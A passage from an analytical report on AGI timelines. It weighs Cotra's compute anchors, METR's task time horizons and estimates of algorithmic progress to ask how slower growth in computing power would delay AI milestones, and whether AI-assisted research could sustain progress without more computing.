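At recent growth rates, the model depends much less on chips. If a dollar keeps buying 32% more computing each year, the price of computing has to fall only by a factor of about 25 over the twelve years in the table's last row. Most of the growth in computing has to come from spending, and almost half of the twelve orders of magnitude come from better algorithms. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition, and this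 turned out to be the more important criticism.

### Which anchors have training runs passed?

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after 2020, the same training would have taken about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is ten times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor. At the measured growth rate, leading training runs would have passed that median around the end of 2024.

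The result is evidence against the idea that AI could learn as efficiently as a child, using only a lifetime's worth of computing. It hardly affects the rest of the forecast, because Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Each anchor is a range, so passing its median doesn't rule it out. A model could also pass the correct anchor and still fall short of AGI because it was trained on the wrong data or in the wrong way.

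Alexander says the anchor based on tasks lasting seconds has also been ruled out. He cites METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take skilled humans. He writes that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that in early 2026 they were approaching tasks that take a day. In May, METR put the length of task that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time at 16 hours or more. Such models are still not generally accepted as AGI, so doing short tasks is evidently not enough.

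But Cotra's short-horizon anchor is an amount of computation, and Grok 4's training still used about a thousand times less. Her horizon measures how much data it takes to judge a change to the model, while METR's measures the length of finished tasks. If models trained with that much less computation can do hours of work, they probably don't need training examples as long as the tasks themselves. So the medium and long anchors look too high, at least for work like METR's tests, which are mostly about software.

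If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from Grok 4's level, training runs would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the genome anchor in 2029, the medium-horizon anchor in 2030, the long-horizon anchor in 2033 and the evolution anchor in 2037. Keeping to that schedule until 2033 would take a run of about 10^31 FLOP, and even a run a tenth of that size could need a cluster costing over a trillion dollars.

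## How much would slower computing growth delay AGI?

If developers can't afford runs of that size on schedule, computing growth will slow and AGI will probably arrive later than the trend suggests. The length of the delay depends largely on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate once computing growth slows.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that slower computing growth would delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by four to seven years. The estimate uses METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, and assumes that slower computing growth also slows research on algorithms.

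### What the time horizon measures

METR gives AI models software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports two figures for each model: the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time, and the length it should complete 80% of the time. To find them, METR (2026) fits a separate curve to each model's results. The curve has this form:

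chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^s)

The number s controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A curve with s = 1 fits both figures.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

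### From computing power to time horizons

Whitfill and his colleagues start by assuming that the time horizon depends on effective compute:

time horizon = F(training compute × algorithmic efficiency)

F can be any smooth function. They also assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use computing power too:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

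Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms get better. If experimental compute grows steadily, the rate of algorithmic progress settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Above that rate, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and progress slows down, while below it progress speeds up. Half of any adjustment happens within months.

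If companies expand training and experiments at the same rate, the two assumptions combine into one formula:

growth of time horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the elasticity was constant from 2019 to 2025 because compute and horizons both grew steadily over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate of fourfold growth gives twofold growth.

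The estimated elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute is about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95. The horizon then grows 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or 0.89, times as fast as compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, as METR observed. If compute grows twofold a year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

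The second assumption matters a great deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by only 27%, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to less than ten.

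Researchers' labour could also keep algorithms improving. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the formula, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They don't allow for AI taking over the research, so their result would not hold if AI could speed up progress without more computing.

### Testing the formula on Llama and Qwen

With fixed algorithms, the formula predicts that a plot of horizon against training compute is a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Whitfill and his colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the remaining horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

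They fitted 30 data points with one shared slope but let the line for each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level. The shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. The team therefore recalculated how much compute each model would have needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of size and text. This raised R² to 0.949.

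A curve that allows for diminishing returns fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families. Algorithms stay the same within a family, so the test also can't show whether they would improve more slowly if researchers had less computing power for experiments. The evidence that they would is that compute and horizons grew steadily over the same years, but something else could have driven the growth in horizons.

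### How late would the milestones be?

To project the horizon, Whitfill and his colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts from September 2025. Under those forecasts, computing power would keep growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate OpenAI forecast for 2029–2030.

In this projection, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only two years, but it grows to seven if compute has diminishing returns.

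Slower growth delays harder milestones more because AI is further from reaching them when the slowdown begins. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and compares doubling every four months, roughly the recent rate, with doubling every eight. It counts 167 hours in a working month and 2,000 in a working year, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 8 months each | Delay |
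|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 27 months | 14 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 56 months | 28 months |

If growth slows only after a year, the horizon will already have doubled three times. It will then reach a working month about six weeks late and a working year 16 months late.

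A higher reliability target increases the delay, just as a longer task does. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it has to double two more times to reach the same length. If slower computing growth makes each doubling take four months longer, those two doublings add eight months to the delay.

### Did horizons follow compute in 2025 and 2026?

METR (2026) published new horizons for 14 models in January, using a larger set of tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the leading horizon on these tasks doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. The faster rate is sevenfold growth a year. Compute would have had to grow about ninefold a year to produce that rate with the multiplier of 0.89. But training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and OpenAI's total computing capacity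 grew about fourfold a year through 2025.

Part of the acceleration may have been a one-time gain. In 2024 developers began training models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. This training used little compute at first, so developers could expand it quickly without increasing their total compute as much. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) noted that the data fit a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by growth close to the historical rate.

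AI may also have started to speed up AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI helping with research.

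That is a problem for the formula, in which progress speeds up only if compute grows faster. But outsiders can't fully check METR's 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found convincing. METR's statement about training compute also leaves out the compute used for experiments, which the formula includes. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. He adds that part of Anthropic's progress came from catching up with its competitors.

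The evidence also depends partly on models the public can't use. TheZvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single step up with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The Anthropic result concerns an index of benchmark scores, so it doesn't directly measure changes in the time horizon.

It therefore looks doubtful that progress would slow in strict proportion to compute growth, though it would probably still slow. If the recent gains depend on compute, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time of AI time horizons from about four months to eight. The slowdown would be milder if AI assistance can keep improving algorithms without more compute. If reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost that is now fading, horizon growth could slow even before compute growth does.

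Higher spending plans have a limited effect on the projected delays because the formula depends on how fast compute grows. OpenAI raised its planned spending by 43% during 2026. If it spent 43% more every year, the growth rate would stay the same and the horizon would be about 37% longer at any given date. With the horizon doubling every seven months, each milestone would arrive about three months earlier.

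OpenAI's signed contracts would imply a much larger slowdown. By Bernstein's count, the company's yearly spending rises from about $50 billion in 2026 to a peak of $184 billion in 2031, an average increase of 30% a year. If a dollar buys 32% more computing each year, OpenAI's computing power grows 1.7-fold a year, and by the formula the horizon doubles about every year and a half. OpenAI will probably sign more contracts before 2031, so its computing power should grow faster.

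### Why the latest horizons are uncertain

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which made it difficult to tell where its abilities ended. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than it would take to go from 16 hours to a working month.

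*The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models with time horizons above 16 hours out of its trend because METR has said that its task set couldn't reliably measure horizons that long. This excludes the least reliable figures, but also the newest models, which would show whether growth has changed.

The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts would lengthen horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's timings are consistently off by as much as people differ from each other, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time is much more reliable, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves every horizon by the same factor. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of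 the analysis. However, the analysis couldn't test whether METR's more skilled participants had attempted the harder tasks, and if they had, the doubling time could change.

A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean that AI's underlying ability is growing steadily, either. The chart measures ability by how long tasks take people, and a tenfold increase in task length may be a harder step for AI at some lengths than at others. One way to study this is to compare each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long it takes people, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) does for 228 tasks.

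*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest update. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks should help METR measure the newest models, although people may disagree about whether an AI has done an open-ended task well.

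### What separates a month-long horizon from AGI

A model with a one-month horizon could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares such a task with a new employee's first project, which requires little knowledge of how the company works. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that software tasks don't measure general intelligence.

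METR (2026) warns against assuming that people can hand a model any task shorter than its horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the curve that fits Mythos Preview, the horizon falls from 16 hours at 50% reliability to 20 minutes at 98%. The 20-minute figure depends on the curve holding well outside the two points used to draw it, but it shows how much the horizon shrinks when a task requires high reliability.

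Models also do better when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily reward correct answers during training. In its November update, METR tested judgement by asking models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't find any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested on real work at Epoch AI met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

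Data from inside AI companies show the same difficulty. In November OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for running and serving models (25%).

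Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range of task lengths allows a rough comparison with METR's own tasks. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours by October, doubling roughly every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. OpenAI says its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so part of the rise may not come from better models.

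Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about 9. The horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Experts can finish some benchmark tasks up to ten times as fast as METR's participants, which explains part of the gap. Much of the rest may arise because goals in real work are often unclear and tasks depend on one another.

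In 2025 Redwood Research expected that once AI could do one-month tasks with 80% reliability, it would take about two more years for AI to be able to do all research engineering, even with AI speeding up the work. It thought automating the rest of AI research, including deciding what to study, might take another three months to a year and a half. In OpenAI's report, staff said that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind its recent models and were better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue. One researcher doubted that this advantage would last long.

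### Why AGI might come soon or much later

Some forecasters think AGI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. If developers quickly make training runs much larger, they have a good chance of reaching the computing power AGI needs by about 2030. If they don't reach it before growth slows, each further increase will take longer.

Suppose AGI requires an unknown amount of compute, somewhere within the ten orders of magnitude above today's largest training run. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude, each one developers cross adds 10 percentage points to the chance of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year. Suppose also that this rate continues from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, when growth may slow.

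| Orders of magnitude a year from 2031 | Added chance each year | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | Chance reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 90% | End of 2034 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 65% | End of 2038 |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 40% | 53% | End of 2046 |

A slowdown in 2031 doesn't change the chance of AGI by 2030, but it can delay by more than a decade the date when the chance of AGI reaches 80%. These probabilities are as of the start of 2027. If developers crossed the first four orders of magnitude without reaching AGI, only six would remain, and the chance of AGI arriving within each one would then be about 17%.

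These percentages depend entirely on the assumptions. The illustration treats AGI as certain once developers reach the right amount of compute, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasters have assumed this link between compute and AGI, not demonstrated it. The illustration also assumes that the requirement falls within the ten orders of magnitude. If the possible requirements spanned twenty orders, as in Cotra's model, each order would add only 5%. If most of the probability lay just above the compute used in today's training runs, a slowdown would matter much less.

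The effect of slower computing growth also depends on whether algorithmic progress relies on compute. *From AGI to ASI* puts growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, which leaves 2.5-fold for the other gains in a tenfold annual increase in effective compute. If compute growth fell to twofold and those gains continued at the same rate, effective compute would grow fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If they slowed in proportion, as Whitfill's formula implies, it would grow about threefold, or 0.5 orders.

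### Current forecasts and what they assume about compute

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon tend to assume that AI reaches major milestones before computing growth slows. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicts that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028 and outperform people at more than 95% of today's intellectual work by the end of 2029. It notes that compute growth might slow around 2030, after the dates it predicts for these milestones.

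The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up its own development. According to Naam, its 2025 scenario AI 2027 had AI doing software tasks longer than a year by the end of 2027. The project has since revised its forecasts, and its April 2026 update, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, estimates that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

Redwood Research's 2025 forecast was more cautious, with a 15% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 and a 45% chance by the start of 2033. Redwood expected growth in computing to start slowing around 2029, so most of its probability fell in years when progress might be slower.

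Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. If he is right, even some of the forecasts that expect AGI soon would have to move to later dates.

Forecasts that combine many people's answers are harder to connect to compute, because each person can make different assumptions about hardware, money and algorithms. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI, a relatively loose standard, in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

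The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's standard for AGI is demanding because AI has to do better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

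| Forecast | Milestone and date | Assumption about compute | Effect of a slowdown from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, 2025 scenario | Software tasks longer than a year, by end of 2027 | AI speeds up research before compute becomes the main limit | None if the scenario is on time |
| *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* | AI beats people at over 95% of intellectual work, by end of 2029 | Growth may slow around 2030 | Small |
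| Redwood Research | 45% chance of fully automated AI research by start of 2033 | Growth starts to slow around 2029 | Already included |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, October 2032 | No shared assumption | Possibly large |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI in 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | No shared assumption | Depends on what each person expected |
| Toby Ord | No single date | Progress slows appreciably from 2027 | Slowdown begins earlier |

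## Could better algorithms replace more computing power?

If growth in computing power slows, AI could keep improving through better algorithms, but only if researchers can find them without running ever larger experiments. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress fall between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, well above the 1.3-fold that Cotra assumed. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

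### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by picking a level of performance and tracking how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. This measure also includes gains from better training data.

In 2024 Anson Ho and other researchers, mostly at Epoch AI, applied this method to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithms improved about threefold a year. They covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later training in skills such as reasoning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, including a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

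Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within a family, as Whitfill and colleagues did, using three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Progress was therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold a year.

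That result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and fourfold progress, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k means that extra computing seems to help less, which leaves more of the improvement to be explained by algorithms. Including the uncertainty in each estimate widens the range to between 1- and 50-fold.

Differences in developers' skill can also skew estimates of algorithmic progress. If the developers with the most computing also have the best algorithms, this kind of analysis attributes some of the gains from algorithms to computing and underestimates algorithmic progress. The error is reversed if developers with less computing have better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, including later training, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

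### Why catching up is faster

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can match an existing model, which is easier than building a better one. For example, researchers trained a small language model called DistilBERT to imitate Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took only 3% of the computing. But somebody had to train BERT first, and DistilBERT didn't advance the frontier.

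*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks how the least training compute any model had needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks fell over time. Across the scores, the median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

Few models set a new record for low compute at each score, so the individual rates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the 2025 benchmark study with Ho, argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. He withdrew the objection after MIRI's author removed them and the median stayed at 16-fold. He still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models may have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks and often use more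 computing to answer each question. But he agreed that threefold was too low a rate for catching up. MIRI forecast a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

These figures show how soon competitors could copy an AGI. Predicting when the first one will arrive requires knowing how fast algorithms are improving at the frontier, which is harder to measure because nobody trained older algorithms with today's amounts of computing power.

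### Gains that appear only at large scale

Much of the measured progress in algorithms may depend on training runs getting larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested improved training efficiency less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other innovations still brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, while the 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

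They explained most of the difference by looking at how gains change with scale. The biggest innovation was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In their experiments, a transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that it would be about 77 times as efficient at the computing scale of 2017 and 352 times at that of 2023.

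A second innovation, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, contributed a 3.7-fold gain at 2023's scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 3,360-fold, and the two innovations together account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

This makes any single rate of progress misleading. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers with the mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but they remain about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The 63% comes entirely from larger training runs, without any new ideas.

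If training runs stopped growing, these innovations would therefore stop producing gains. Researchers might also miss new innovations, because an algorithm that would be excellent in a large run can look mediocre in a small one.

However, the evidence for this has a large gap. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate to runs more than 100,000 times as large. The experiments also didn't test better data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the progress. It says models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. That suggests the improvement came more from better data than from scale, although developers publish few figures for their recent models.

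Developers may also have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

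Whitfill's slowdown model assumes that researchers need ever more computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If extra researchers, human or AI, can get more out of each experiment, progress may slow less than the model predicts.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily computing can replace researchers, or the reverse. The elasticity is 2 if companies use 2% more computing per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, which means that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the work.

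The table shows how much total research effort would grow if labour increased while computing stayed fixed. It uses a standard economic formula and gives computing and labour equal weight.

| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| 10,000× | 2× | 100× | 2,550× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even a limitless supply of AI researchers could only double research effort.

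Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the actual elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. They collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one for each company and year. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. That gave an elasticity of 2.58, so computing and labour looked like good substitutes.

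They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those experiments have become more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. If runs grow fivefold a year and a dollar buys 32% more computing each year, a full-size experiment costs 3.8 times as much each year. Companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. With this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to -0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

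The data can't show which version is right. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

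The second version may also underestimate what AI researchers could do. If they could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the usual size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many experiments. But Gundlach's results suggest that small experiments can poorly predict the results of large ones.

### How much is AI speeding up research?

AI companies report that AI has had large effects on their own work. The best-known account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says its Claude models write 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before it released its programming agent, Claude Code. Code output per person has grown about eightfold. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, though, especially if a model writes longer programs than a person would.

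Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In July OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The OpenAI figures show how heavily its researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

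Cunningham, who works for METR, and his co-authors asked whether this help is enough for AI progress to keep speeding up without more people or computers. That would require a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to speed up research enough to produce at least one more point.

They estimated each step roughly. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so they assumed that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. Ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points to the index, so a 15% gain in efficiency adds about one point. AI therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15% for every point it gains.

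The actual figure seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive by 2026. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

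The threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and research inputs still grow threefold, AI needs to add only 9.4% per point. At tenfold it needs to add 7.3%, less than the 9% from Anthropic's survey. The conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore relies on a low estimate of algorithmic progress, though the 9% is based on a generous estimate of AI's help. Cunningham and his co-authors also expect the help per point to rise as models improve. Two of them write in METR's note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

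But AI may run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. In a METR test, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more.

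AI may also improve only some parts of the work. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI cuts one process's use by a factor of a thousand, the total still falls by only about half.

The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic doesn't establish whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying process can begin before anyone sees it speed up.

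### What a fixed stock of computers could still do

Ho and colleagues estimate that if developers could no longer enlarge their training runs, better algorithms alone would still raise capabilities by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, a little over half the recent rate of 0.55. By their conversion, METR's time horizon would triple each year instead of growing 7.6-fold. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units corresponds to annual growth of 1.4-fold to 6.3-fold. But these estimates assume that algorithms would improve as fast as before even if computing power for experiments also stopped growing.

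The table compares other assumptions over five years. In the first row, only the kinds of gain Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale continue, at their average of 9% a year. In the other rows, algorithms start out improving threefold a year, but ideas get harder to find, so once algorithms are twice as efficient, the same research effort improves them half as fast. The last column uses Cunningham's conversion to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

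| Assumption | Algorithmic gain in five years | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Only gains that don't depend on scale continue | 1.5× | 3 |
| Research effort stays constant | 6.5× | 12 |
| AI labour doubles research effort, then experiments run short | 12× | 16 |
| AI labour fully replaces researchers and experiments | 243× | 36 |

In the last row, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If the feedback were any stronger, progress would accelerate. Fivefold growth in training compute adds about 10 points every year. So even under the table's most favourable assumption, progress would be slower than if computing power also kept growing.

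The first row is probably too low because it leaves out better data and new designs. Even at 2017's scale, switching to the transformer made training about 77 times as efficient. Another such invention would add about 28 points without new computers, but nobody can say when researchers will find one. The last row applies only if AI does every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as many interdependent tasks, so running more copies of an AI helps less and less if people still have to do some of them.

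A developer could still use a larger share of the fixed stock, and a run ten times as large would give a one-time gain of about 15 points. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate a faster path in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. But some of that growth comes from a richer economy spending more on research, so the result doesn't show what AI could do if nobody could buy more chips.
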